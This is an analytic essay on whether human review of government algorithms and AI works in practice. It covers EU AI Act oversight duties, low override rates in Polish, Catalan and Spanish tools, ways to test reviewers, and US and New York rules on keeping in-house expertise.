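Legal scholars object that Article 14 makes the vendor mainly responsible for oversight. A vendor can design a clear screen and write a good manual, but it does not set the caseload, hire the staff or decide who gets blamed for a wrongly paid benefit. These pressures may do more than any screen to make a caseworker agree with the software. Defenders can reply that Article 26 makes the agency responsible for them. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe how human oversight will work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026. Agencies will have to use the final version and send the results to the national authority. These duties are a reasonable answer on paper, but a description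 written in advance can be as optimistic as the forms that American agencies complete for hiring tools.

Critics also doubt the clause on automation bias. It requires the provider to help overseers "remain aware" of the bias, but a person can know about a bias and still have it. Awareness is also very hard for a regulator to check, because a caseworker who accepted a wrong score may have relied on it too much or may have weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. The best reply is that the clause can lead to better design as well as warnings. A provider could show the bank statements before the score and test on real caseworkers whether this helps them catch errors. But a provider that only printed a warning in the manual could also argue that it had complied.

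A broader objection is that oversight can make a bad system look safe. The EDPS says it is wrong to assume that people and machines work better in combination, that operators have the authority to decide, or that they have suitable ways to override the system. An agency that believed these things might buy software it should have rejected, trusting its staff to catch the errors. The act's defenders can reply that Article 14(2) treats oversight as a supplement to the other requirements, so a provider may not sell an inaccurate system on the ground that somebody will be watching it. This reply is convincing on the law, but it assumes that regulators will enforce the other requirements.

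Finally, naming an overseer may give an agency someone to blame. If the hairdresser loses her home, the city can say that a trained caseworker had full authority to reverse the score. He might answer that he had only a minute per file. He would have a point under Article 26, which requires the city to give him the necessary support as well as the authority. But the city might not be fined for failing to provide that support, since the act lets each member state decide how far to impose fines on its own public bodies.

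## Do officials who must review AI output really review it?

Governments have for more than a decade put officials in positions similar to that of the hypothetical caseworker with a minute per file. According to the available figures, staff rarely depart from a system's recommendations. That could mean they aren't checking, or that they check and find little to correct.

### Forty-one policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the output, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green compared what people are expected to do under these policies with research findings on people who work with algorithms.

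He concluded that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. Officials who are free to disagree with a tool often don't, or do so in the wrong cases. Requiring meaningful input also presupposes that somebody knows how to provide it. Regulators were still working on this when the Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledged that "meaningful human intervention" had no full definition yet.

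Green also argues that these policies make faulty tools easier to adopt. Suppose critics show that a city's fraud score is often wrong. The city replies that a trained official checks every result, and the council approves a tool it would otherwise have rejected. If the official then misses most of the errors, residents are worse off than if the city had never promised review. Similarly, Austria's ban on the jobseeker system was lifted in 2020 because counselors had the final say.

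This argument depends on what the council would have done without the promise. If it would have bought the tool anyway, even an inattentive reviewer who catches one error in ten does some good. Green's remedy works in either case. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and win democratic approval before they adopt the tool. That burden seems reasonable, but someone has to decide what counts as evidence. Green studied policies and earlier research, so his count of 41 does not measure how often officials in any particular office correct a machine.

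### Poland's job centers

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three groups. A counselor interviewed each person and entered the answers to 16 questions, and the software combined these with eight facts already on file. The software put about a third of people in the group with the lowest "employment potential", which shut them out of most job programs. They could not appeal, but the counselor could change the result.

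Counselors hardly ever changed the software's results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry data from 2015 in which staff had changed 0.58% of results. Nearly half of the counselors (49.3%) had changed a result at least once, so many of them knew how to do it. Counselors could accept a result without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change.

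Counselors also had very little time. In 2014, each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counselor had to fill in. In 2015, most interviews took no more than four minutes. One short-staffed office estimated seven minutes per interview and 60 to 70 interviews a day, which would fill a working day without a break.

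HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many staff let the computer decide, while others used its result as one part of a broader assessment. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of staff in an official evaluation called the tool useless in their everyday work. People who think a tool is useless but still accept almost all its results probably don't accept them because they believe it is accurate.

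The 0.58% leaves out some human influence, because counselors could also affect the result through the answers they entered. The questionnaire had no box for homelessness, for example, so they had to pick something else, such as "too much competition". One approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the bottom group whatever the automatic score. Counselors who chose answers to get the result they wanted would not have needed to override anything. They exercised real judgment, but the unemployed person couldn't see or correct the answers they had ticked.

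The correction rate may also have risen later. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that it stayed below 4%, which is still low but could be several times the earlier figure. The government dropped the tool in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind it.

### Prisons in Catalonia and police in Spain

Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm someone in prison or fail to return from leave. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview the inmate and rate up to 43 risk factors, and the program calculates a risk level. About 100 "validators" then decide whether that level fits the information. Officials use the result when they consider leave, transfers and parole.

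Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, told AlgorithmWatch that validators agreed with the RisCanvi program "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). Workload may be part of the reason here too, since the boards that decide on prison leave and security classification in Catalonia made about 870 decisions a week in 2023. But RisCanvi depends much more on professional judgment than the Polish tool did, because trained staff rate the risk factors, so a validator who agrees with the program is partly agreeing with colleagues who have met the inmate.

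Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again, and the result affects how much police protection the woman gets. Officers fill in a questionnaire and may change the resulting score. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a 2014 study in which officers left the score unchanged 95% of the time. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had no access to the system's code or data and relied on documents and interviews. It concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. Its summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, adds that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked.

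| Tool | What the result affects | Share of results that staff changed | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Access to job programs | 0.58% | Ministry data, 2015 |
| RisCanvi (Catalonia) | Prison leave, transfers and parole | 5% or less | An official's estimate, about 2021 |
| VioGén (Spain) | Police protection | About 5% | A study from 2014 |

These figures are old, and at the time all three tools added up points or applied a fixed statistical formula, unlike today's AI. Officials who review a language model's written draft, as Nevada's appeals referees do, can check the stated reasons as well as the result, which might make errors easier to find. But well-written reasons might also make officials less inclined to look for errors.

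### What an override rate can and cannot show

Suppose a tool gets 5% of cases wrong and its reviewers change 0.58% of the results, the rate among the Polish counselors. In 10,000 cases, the tool makes 500 errors and the reviewers make 58 changes. Even if every change fixes an error, the reviewers correct only about 12% of the errors, and the other 442 people receive a wrong decision with an official's approval. If half the changes are mistaken, the reviewers correct about 6% of the errors and add 29 new ones.

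The 5% error rate is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the tool were wrong in 50 of the 10,000 cases, 58 changes would be enough to fix them all. At the rate reported for VioGén, reviewers would make 500 changes, which could in principle correct every error if the tool were wrong 5% of the time, but at most a quarter of its errors if it were wrong 20% of the time.

An override rate therefore combines several things that an agency would want to know separately:

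override rate = (tool's error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of correct results × share of those wrongly changed)

Defenders of a tool can give Justice Kagan's answer in the phone-charge case, that a low rate does not prove inattention.

Some evidence from Catalonia supports this defense. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi for years, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts, helps officials make consistent decisions and tends to be more lenient than they are. If that is right, a validator who overrode it more often might mainly keep more people in prison.

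For a forecasting tool like RisCanvi, the override rate should be compared with the errors that a competent person could have found, such as a wrongly recorded conviction or a completed treatment program that nobody had entered. In a 2014 official report, RisCanvi had rated 77% of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, but also 43% of those who did not. These figures imply that about 18% of the flagged inmates reoffended, against about 5% of those rated low risk, so the tool was telling riskier groups from safer ones. Most flagged inmates did not reoffend, but nobody reading the files could have known which ones would not, so a validator could not have been expected to catch all of these cases.

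The Polish figure is harder to defend this way. The ministry had tuned its formula to place set shares of people in each group, but had not tested whether the groups matched what people needed. Nobody could therefore say how often the tool was wrong, and the lack of an appeal removed another way to find out. In Spain, The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. It also describes Lobna Hemid, whom the system rated as low risk in 2022. Police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The case shows that an uncorrected error can be fatal, but not whether the officers considered the score before accepting it.

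A high override rate would not prove that review works either. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over a hundred studies of people and AI systems working together. Combining the two gave worse results than using the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it helped when the people were better. Reviewers may therefore do more harm as tools improve, unless they learn which cases to leave alone. However, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies RisCanvi, cites research in which prison risk assessments were most accurate when trained professionals followed a structured method and could overrule the model. The power to override seems worth keeping in that setting, even if staff should use it sparingly.

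### Telling review from nominal sign-off

The most direct way to find out which explanation is right is to plant errors, as the federal hospital could in its batch of résumés. Suppose reviewers at a benefits office correct 58 of 10,000 recommendations, an override rate of 0.58%, and the office secretly adds 200 wrong recommendations to their ordinary work. If the reviewers catch 180 of the 200, they are catching about 90% of errors. The tool then probably made only about 64 errors in the 10,000 cases, so it is good and the reviewers are doing their job. If they catch only 20, the tool probably made about 580 errors, and the reviewers approved more than 500 of them.

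The calculation assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and that the 58 corrections were right. An obvious error, such as a refusal letter addressed to the wrong person, would test very little. Reviewers also shouldn't know which week the test takes place. Airport scanners already test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

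Green also discusses having officials decide before they see the machine's answer, as the more careful of the hairdresser's caseworkers did. This also produces useful data. Say an official's first decision differs from the tool's in 80 of 1,000 cases, and the official switches to the tool's answer in 75 of them. The official may have found evidence in the tool's output that they had missed, or may simply have given in. A supervisor could read those 75 files to find out which. This method takes up most of the time the tool was meant to save, so an agency might use it on one file in 50.

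Time records are cheaper to collect but less informative. They can show that an official didn't review a case, because nobody can read a 60-page file in 90 seconds, but they can't confirm a review, because a file may be open on the screen while the official does something else. An average such as Poland's 5.2 minutes, or the 12 minutes in DOGE's plan for repealing regulations, is most useful when it can be compared with the amount of material. It also helps to check whether the time varies with the length of the file. An official who spends four minutes on every file, whether it has three pages or 60, is probably not reading the long ones.

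Someone also has to check whether officials' changes were right. In a benefits office, senior staff could decide a mixed sample of changed and unchanged cases again, without knowing which were which. Forecasts of violence are much harder to check. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and no attack follows, the officer may have been wrong, or the extra protection may have worked. An inmate who stays in prison because a validator raised his risk level cannot prove the validator wrong. Outside audits can help with some of this, but an audit of scores does not measure how carefully validators read them. Euronews (2024) reports that one audit firm, Dribia, got access to Catalan data from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious discriminatory bias in RisCanvi. The official audit report, *Auditoria algorisme RisCanvi informe final*, also recommended that experts review how staff use the tool and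 where it sets the cutoffs between risk levels.

Agencies seldom have to run any of these tests, even under the US hiring memo, which depends on officials really reviewing the output. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, would be a good place to start. Companies in the pilot use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, and a clinician must make any denial. Planting errors in the AI's recommendations could show how often clinicians reject bad ones, which can't be learned from the number of denials alone. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to survey staff about how often they override AI and to watch them at work. Observation would be especially valuable because a count of overrides would have missed Polish counselors' influence on the answers.

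Laws could also do more about the conditions that discourage review. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish tool, finds that policy, office organization, staff professionalism and the technology affect how well front-line staff can oversee a system. This finding is more hopeful than Green's, because an agency can change a caseload or remove a warning message more easily than it can change human psychology.

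### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and the organization behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, uses "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person formally decides but has so little influence that the process is effectively automatic. Green draws on both ideas. A quasi-automated process can easily turn an official into a moral crumple zone, because the official is named in the process and could, on paper, have stopped the error.

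Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software wrongly matched his face to an image of a thief. The police chief blamed sloppy work by the investigators. The criticism was fair, since they had done too little to check the match, but it drew attention away from the department's decision to give them software prone to such errors.

A human's formal role can also keep a system outside legal safeguards. Eticas notes that a Spanish statute on automated government action, which includes provisions for auditing, covers only systems with no human involvement. VioGén falls outside the statute because officers can change its score, even though they usually don't. Eticas also found it unclear who is responsible for a woman's final risk level. AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate in Catalonia would find it very hard to challenge a RisCanvi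 result, because judges regard the decision as the prison administration's. Alejandro Huergo, a law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR had "a big hole for these cases". The *SCHUFA* ruling has since narrowed that hole, at least for decisions that the article covers.

Fear of blame also affects how officials review. Professionals who use VioGén and RisCanvi set aside their own judgment partly because of pressure to be cautious, according to Martínez Cristóbal (2026). A validator who lowers an inmate's risk level will have to justify that decision if the inmate then attacks someone. If the validator leaves a high score in place, they will probably never learn that the inmate would have been harmless. Officials can therefore have good personal reasons to agree with a score that seems too high.

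An official who signs without looking, despite having the file, the knowledge and an hour to read it, deserves much of the blame for the result. But an agency that wants to hold reviewers responsible could start by removing the penalty for disagreeing. The Polish ministry asked counselors to explain themselves only when they changed a result. It could also have asked for reasons in a random sample of the cases where they agreed, and given them enough time to form a judgment.

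## Does any law require an agency to keep its own experts?

An agency needs enough officials to give each case time, and they need to know the work to judge cases well. Few laws require agencies to maintain either this level of staffing or this expertise. The closest requirement in US federal law is a 2011 policy on the use of contractors. Some statutes reserve particular tasks for judges, doctors or scientists, and New York State forbids agencies from transferring employees' existing duties to AI.

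### The same duty with a twelfth of the staff

Suppose a federal benefits office receives 3,600 applications a day, an AI system recommends a decision on each, and the law requires an official to approve every decision. Each official has six hours a day to review cases. At 12 minutes a case, the time DOGE's plan allowed for each proposed repeal, an official can review 30 cases a day, so the office needs 120 officials. At one minute a case, an official can review 360, so the office needs ten. The office can therefore comply with a twelfth of the staff, because a named official still signs every decision.

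The smaller office would also struggle without its AI. If the vendor withdrew the model and each claim took an hour to decide from scratch, 120 reviewers could decide 720 claims a day, a fifth of the workload. Ten reviewers could decide 60, or one claim in 60. The larger office would fall behind too, but it could deal with the most urgent claims and test a replacement model against a useful number of decisions made by hand.

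A rule can require more than a signature and still let an agency rely on a single reviewer. An early version of New York's 2025 bill, published by the State Senate, defined meaningful human review as review by "one or more individuals" who understood the system. The EU AI Act requires competent overseers but sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must generally verify a match.

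A rule could preserve officials' skill directly by requiring the office to decide some claims without AI. If the rule covered 5% of claims, the office would need 30 officials to decide 180 claims a day by hand. Including the ten who approve the AI's recommendations, it would need 40 officials, a third of the larger staff. The 30 would keep practicing the work, but an official would still spend only a minute on each of the other claims.

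### Work that only federal employees may do

The US government has faced a similar problem with contractors. A 1998 statute defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) forbids agencies from contracting out such work.

According to *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), the law firm Schwabe's marked-up copy of the rules, the ban covers determining agency policy, choosing federal employees, and holding hearings on eligibility for government programs. Contractors also may not adjudicate cases, apart from arbitration and similar ways of settling disputes.

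A second list covers work that contractors usually may do, but that can become off-limits depending on how they do it and how the agency supervises them. It includes helping to develop regulations and interpreting statutes for officials. One odd result of the two lists is that a contractor may help to draft a nationwide regulation but may not draft an agency's reply to a letter from Congress.

Before an agency buys services, someone must certify in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The FAR directs agencies to focus on how far the contract would restrict the discretion, responsibility or accountability of the officials who use the contractor's work. This is a sensible test because an official can formally remain the decision-maker even when the contractor's work leaves very little to decide.

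Dooling and Potter's warning about contractors who help write rules concerns work on the second list. Each contract may be lawful, but after ten years of them the agency may have nobody left who has written a rule. In the abstract reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, Dooling accepts that contractors and AI can legitimately assist, but calls policy decisions "human terrain". An agency's staff may find it harder to keep control of those decisions if they have stopped doing the analysis that leads up to them.

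### The 2011 policy letter

Congress addressed this gradual loss in a defense act for 2009. The act required OMB to develop criteria for reserving some jobs for government staff, so that agencies would keep "sufficient organic expertise and technical capacity", according to the Congressional Research Service. OMB's Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) responded with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011).

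The letter created a category of "critical functions", the work an agency needs to carry out and keep control of its mission. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must have enough federal employees with the training, experience and expertise to understand what it needs, develop alternatives, manage the work product and monitor the contractor. Officials decide case by case how many are enough, considering the agency's mission, the complexity of the work, the need for specialists and the damage if a contractor failed to deliver.

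This rule comes closer than any other general US rule to requiring in-house expertise. Applied to the benefits office, it would rightly raise the questions of whether ten reviewers could tell a good batch of recommendations from a bad one at a minute per recommendation, and what would happen to claimants if the vendor withdrew the model. An honest assessment would very probably find that ten reviewers are too few.

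The policy letter is weaker on enforcement, because each agency assesses itself and the letter sets no minimum number of staff. About 30,000 people sent OFPP a form letter asking it to treat critical functions as inherently governmental, which would have barred contractors from performing them. About 240 others sent a different form letter, warning that the policy would discourage agencies from using helpful contractors. OFPP still allowed contractors to perform critical functions, and said that an agency could often fix overreliance on them by putting more resources into managing its contracts. That may not preserve much expertise, because a contract manager can confirm that a vendor delivered 3,600 recommendations on time without knowing whether any of them was right.

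Courts are unlikely to require agencies to keep their own experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, even a ruling that the Constitution makes a function inherently governmental would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out.

### What the procurement rewrite kept

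In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR to remove anything not required by statute and simplify the rest. The first round kept the 2011 letter as a requirement, according to *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7* (Koses, 2025), a memo to purchasing staff at the General Services Administration (GSA). The ban on contracting out inherently governmental work also remains, mostly in plainer English.

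The rewrite removed the rules for competitions between government staff and private bidders. Congress has blocked such competitions since 2008. The rewrite also removed a clause that gave federal employees first claim on a contractor's job openings when their work moved to that contractor. The permanent rule proposed in June 2026 would drop the clause too (Federal Register, 2026). The clause did not keep experts in government, but it gave them a way to continue doing the work, and the agency could still call on them through the contract.

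The deleted rules also stated a policy that agencies should perform inherently governmental activities "with Government personnel". The surviving text only bars agencies from using contracts to perform them. When the only alternative to a contractor is an employee, the two versions have the same effect. AI adds a third option, because the agency can run the software itself.

The June proposals would move the ban to a different part of the FAR without changing its substance, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. But any section that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the government renewed it. OMB (2026) presents this as a regular review, with public input, to keep the rulebook from growing wastefully again. The ban has some protection from expiring because Congress defined the term. The list of examples seems less protected, and agencies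 probably rely on it more than on the definition. The law firm Wiley's note *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that the proposals gave no date for final rules.

### Does any of this apply to AI?

There seems to be no public example of an agency applying the 2011 letter to an AI system. The FAR's lists describe contractors and do not mention software that makes or drafts decisions.

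They could still cover some purchases. If a vendor hosted a model that decided benefit claims by itself, the agency would arguably be paying a contractor to adjudicate. If the model only recommended an answer and an official signed it, the vendor's work would look more like the support on the second list. The agency would then have to consider how much the arrangement restricted the official's discretion. An official with one minute per claim has hardly any discretion in practice, so a strict reader of the FAR might say that the contractor was adjudicating.

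If an agency ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers, there would be no service contract to examine. The agency would still have to explain how software could perform a function that, by definition, federal employees must perform. It would presumably answer, as it would in a dispute about delegation, that its employees were performing the function and using the software as a tool.

The duty to keep control of critical functions would be easier to extend, because the questions it raises hardly change when a model and its vendor replace the contractor. OMB could extend it in a short memo. But GSA encourages its staff to consult AI before people, at least for routine questions. The Koses memo, which keeps the letter in force, advises purchasing staff with questions about the new rules to "Try asking GSAi first", referring to the agency's chatbot, and to email the policy office if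 they are still unsure.

### Tasks that a statute reserves for qualified people

A few federal statutes require agencies to have particular kinds of experts. One requires each agency to appoint "as many administrative law judges as are necessary" for its trial-type hearings. Legal duties about staff numbers are rare, and the number of judges necessary under this one depends on how long a case takes. If AI drafts the rulings and judges close twice as many cases, the agency can say it needs half as many judges.

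These judges have more protection than most officials. By statute, an agency can remove one only if a separate board finds good cause after a hearing. The Justice Department said in February 2025 that it considers this protection unconstitutional and would no longer defend it in court. The judges also handle only a minority of federal cases.

Before an initial decision on a disability claim, the Social Security Administration must make "every reasonable effort" to have a qualified physician, psychiatrist or psychologist complete the medical part of the review. This is stricter than a duty to understand the software, because it requires medical qualifications. But the reviewer can be a contractor, and the statute does not say how long they must spend on the file. A psychiatrist who approved one AI assessment a minute might satisfy its wording.

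For air-quality limits, the Clean Air Act requires an independent scientific committee of seven, including at least one physician, to review the standards every five years. If the Environmental Protection Agency's proposal differs in an important way from the committee's advice, the agency must explain why. Scientists outside the agency would have a chance to catch a bad AI analysis of the health studies even if the agency had lost its own experts. But the committee can't do the agency's daily work, and it is easy to disrupt. The agency dismissed all its members in January 2025.

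Each of these statutes protects expertise for a particular task, and Congress passed them for reasons unrelated to AI. Most officials who decide claims, permits and visas have no similar protection.

### What New York's law protects

New York's LOADinG Act more broadly protects the work that public employees already do. The text signed in December 2024, *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 402*, also imposed the human-review duty that the legislature has since repealed.

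According to the Manhattan Institute, the bill was about transparency and oversight for its first year, and its sponsor added the job protections three days before it passed. Unions welcomed them, and Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, praised "commonsense protections for the state workforce".

Under the current text, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), the use of AI may not cause employees to lose their positions, reduce their wages, benefits or non-overtime hours, or result in the transfer of duties they currently perform. If the benefits office were in Albany, it could not install an AI system and dismiss 110 of its 120 reviewers.

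The agency could still let the skills of all 120 employees lapse, because the act requires neither training nor a minimum amount of work done without AI. The act defines AI to cover systems whose predictions, recommendations or decisions directly affect the public. The Manhattan Institute thinks a narrow reading of this definition could exclude a drafting tool if an employee remains formally responsible for the result. Nominal sign-off would then also exempt the tool from the job protections. The institute expects cautious agencies to treat most casework tools as covered anyway, because nobody has yet interpreted the act's main terms.

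The law also does little to protect work that does not exist yet. The 2024 version barred agencies from giving AI future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, but the legislature deleted that ban before it took effect. If New York created a new rent subsidy in 2027, no employee would already be deciding those claims, so the agency could give them to AI from the first day and never develop its own expertise. The act also does not require an agency to replace employees who retire or otherwise leave.

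New York has done little to enforce its remaining rules on human oversight. The Manhattan Institute cites an April 2025 audit in which the state comptroller found no process for checking whether agencies followed the human-oversight terms of the state's AI policy.

### What unions can negotiate

Public employees can also try to protect their work through collective bargaining. In September 2025 the Civil Service Employees Association filed a charge against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office. The union alleged that the office had given case-entry work to automated systems without negotiating, and that members had lost overtime as a result. It relied on bargaining law and its contract because the LOADinG Act did not yet cover counties.

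The act now does, and CSEA's flyer *Legislative Victory* (2026) tells local employees that AI cannot displace them or take over their existing duties. A similar complaint today could rely on the ban on transferring duties, but probably not on the protection for hours, which excludes overtime. The Manhattan Institute found no reported disputes under the act, though such charges usually stay private until someone decides them.

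Another New York bill would involve unions earlier. According to LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, it would require public employers to notify unions at least 12 months before starting to buy AI, and to analyze likely job losses and training needs. The bill was in committee in May 2026. Its training analysis could at least show which skills an agency was about to lose.

Unions help protect an agency's expertise, though imperfectly. They have the money and motive to bring cases, which most claimants lack. But a member who enters case data has the same claim to protection as one who decides difficult appeals, even though the public has much more reason to worry about losing the member who decides appeals.

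### Cuts, at-will posts and *Slaughter*

Meanwhile, the federal government has moved toward a smaller workforce with less job security. As Caputo recounts, one executive order of early 2025 directed agencies to prepare large-scale staff cuts, and another required seven government bodies to shrink to the minimum the law requires. In November 2025, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said that about 317,000 people had left federal service that year and about 68,000 had joined.

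If an agency is ordered to keep only what the law requires, the statutes on judges and doctors matter more. The agency has to keep its administrative law judges, but it can dismiss the analyst who knows why last year's fraud score went wrong. The 2011 letter would do little to protect that analyst because it is executive guidance, not a statute.

In June 2026 a presidential order put into effect OPM's rule making it easier to dismiss career officials in policy-related posts, a category known as Schedule Policy/Career. OPM has estimated that the rule could cover about 50,000 posts. Supporters argue that elected leaders need to be able to remove officials who perform badly or obstruct their policies, and the old procedures could be very slow. But independent review depends on officials feeling free to reject a machine's output. An economist who can lose her job without an appeal may hesitate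 to say that an AI analysis her department head likes is wrong.

On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the leaders of independent expert agencies from dismissal by the President. Caputo sees the ruling as part of an effort to make government easier to understand, because it gives the public one person to hold responsible. The ruling is about agencies' leaders, and making responsibility at the top clearer is a real benefit, but it does not give those leaders any more knowledge of the work below them.

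In *The Chancellor Trap*, a study of AI in government, Niu (2026) describes how authority and knowledge can separate. Emperors in Tang dynasty China used palace eunuchs as messengers because the regular civil service was slow. The messengers gradually began deciding which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. Niu argues that AI systems that select documents and draft decisions can gain similar influence while officials keep the power to sign.

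Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where governments were more capable and more digital. Niu suspects that such governments deal with failures out of public view, but they may also have fewer of them. Because the statistics fit both explanations, they are a weak test of the mechanism that the history illustrates.

Staff shortages have already led one official to question human review. Will reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in October 2026 and wanted AI tools to do the work and "report back to us". Rojas was talking about IT, not decisions on farm loans or food aid, and he would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges on closely monitored networks. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection,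 supported keeping humans in the loop.

Under the 2011 letter, by contrast, an agency with too few people to control a critical function is supposed to find more of them or rely less on outsiders. But OMB, which is responsible for the letter, would have to enforce it against staff cuts that the President ordered.

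## Do these rules slow the replacement of officials, and should they?

A President can order staff cuts in a day. A legal duty slows the replacement of officials only if breaking or obeying it creates difficulties for the agency. A court could overturn a decision, review could take time, the agency could have to wait for tests and approvals, or it could come into conflict with a union or the public.

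### What the duties cost an agency

If each reviewer costs $100,000 a year, the benefits office that could cut its reviewers from 120 to ten by allowing one minute per claim instead of 12 would save $11 million a year. If the office sees a 10% chance that a court will order it to redo a year of decisions, at a cost of $50 million, its expected loss is $5 million and the cut still saves money. The chance would have to exceed 22% for the expected loss to outweigh the savings.

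Few benefits offices have reason to rate the risk of reversal that high. Claimants seldom learn how an official reviewed their files, and a court that finds one claim badly decided will normally send back only that claim. An agency writing a nationwide rule has more to lose, because one successful lawsuit can undo years of work. Fear of reversal is therefore likely to slow the adoption of AI more in rulemaking than in routine claims, although far more of the staff whom AI could replace probably work on routine claims.

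An agency can also reduce its legal risk without keeping any officials. The Department of Health and Human Services recently tried to limit its grants for preventing teenage pregnancy to programs that teach abstinence and "body literacy". Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that Judge Christopher Cooper put the change on hold as "likely arbitrary and capricious". Of seven articles cited in support, two seemed to be invented and three others were not in the journals named. Cooper called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations. Despite the headline, he stopped the new grant terms, not the department's use of AI, and he would very likely have ruled the same way if a person had made up the studies. A single employee with library access or a second AI system could prevent a repeat by checking the citations.

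Review takes time in every case, not just the few that reach a judge. In Nevada's unemployment appeals, proper review can use up the time that AI saves on a simple case, but a much smaller share of what it saves on a long one. A duty to review, if officials carry it out properly, may therefore discourage agencies from automating their easiest cases while leaving them a strong reason to automate the hard ones. Most people would want the reverse. The effect would be smaller if hard cases need more review than Nevada's figures suggest.

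Tests, impact assessments and union negotiations can slow adoption, but mostly before a tool goes into use. Requiring human review can even speed up adoption because, as Green argues, the promise of human oversight makes a faulty tool easier to approve.

### A handful of cases

There is very little public evidence that any of these rules have kept officials in their jobs. It consists of a few cases, and most of their outcomes depended on something other than a human-judgment requirement. There may be more cases, since agencies seldom announce which tools they decided not to buy.

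*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) mentions two American examples. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes, after residents pressed for people to choose where to dig. Digging at sites chosen by people uncovered defective pipes far less often.

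| Case | What happened to the tool | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, scores for jobseekers | The regulator banned it in 2020, and the courts then disagreed | Doubt about whether counselors really decided |
| Poland, profiles of unemployed people | The government dropped it in 2019 | A constitutional ruling against the law behind it |
| Nevada, unemployment appeals | The state delayed it to fix errors | Wrong citations, missed documents and the prospect of court review |
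| Wisconsin, risk scores for offenders | Judges may still use it | Due process: the score may not settle the matter |
| Flint, search for defective pipes | The city dropped it in 2018 | Pressure from residents |

None of the five cases shows an agency keeping an official it would otherwise have replaced. Only the Austrian and Wisconsin cases depended on whether a person was really deciding. Wisconsin's judges kept the decision but continued to use the scores. Austria's system was meant to sort jobseekers, not to replace the counselors who met them.

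Overall figures do not show whether the rules slow replacement either. Reported federal AI uses rose sharply in 2025 despite administrative law and the White House rules, but nobody knows how fast they would have risen without those constraints. Staff numbers are also a poor guide, because the government cut staff by order, not because AI had taken over their work. Many tools so far only save time. Will quotes a State Department official, Gray Barrett, who estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week.

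Britain may eventually provide better evidence. It relaxed its law on solely automated decisions in February 2026, while the EU kept the older version. Researchers could compare how many caseworkers similar benefits offices keep under each law, though they would have to allow for differences in budgets.

### Rules that changed before they applied

Examples of governments loosening the rules are much easier to find. New York repealed its human review requirement before the requirement took effect, the EU postponed its oversight duties for high-risk AI systems, and the White House dropped the notice and opt-out requirements it had set a year earlier.

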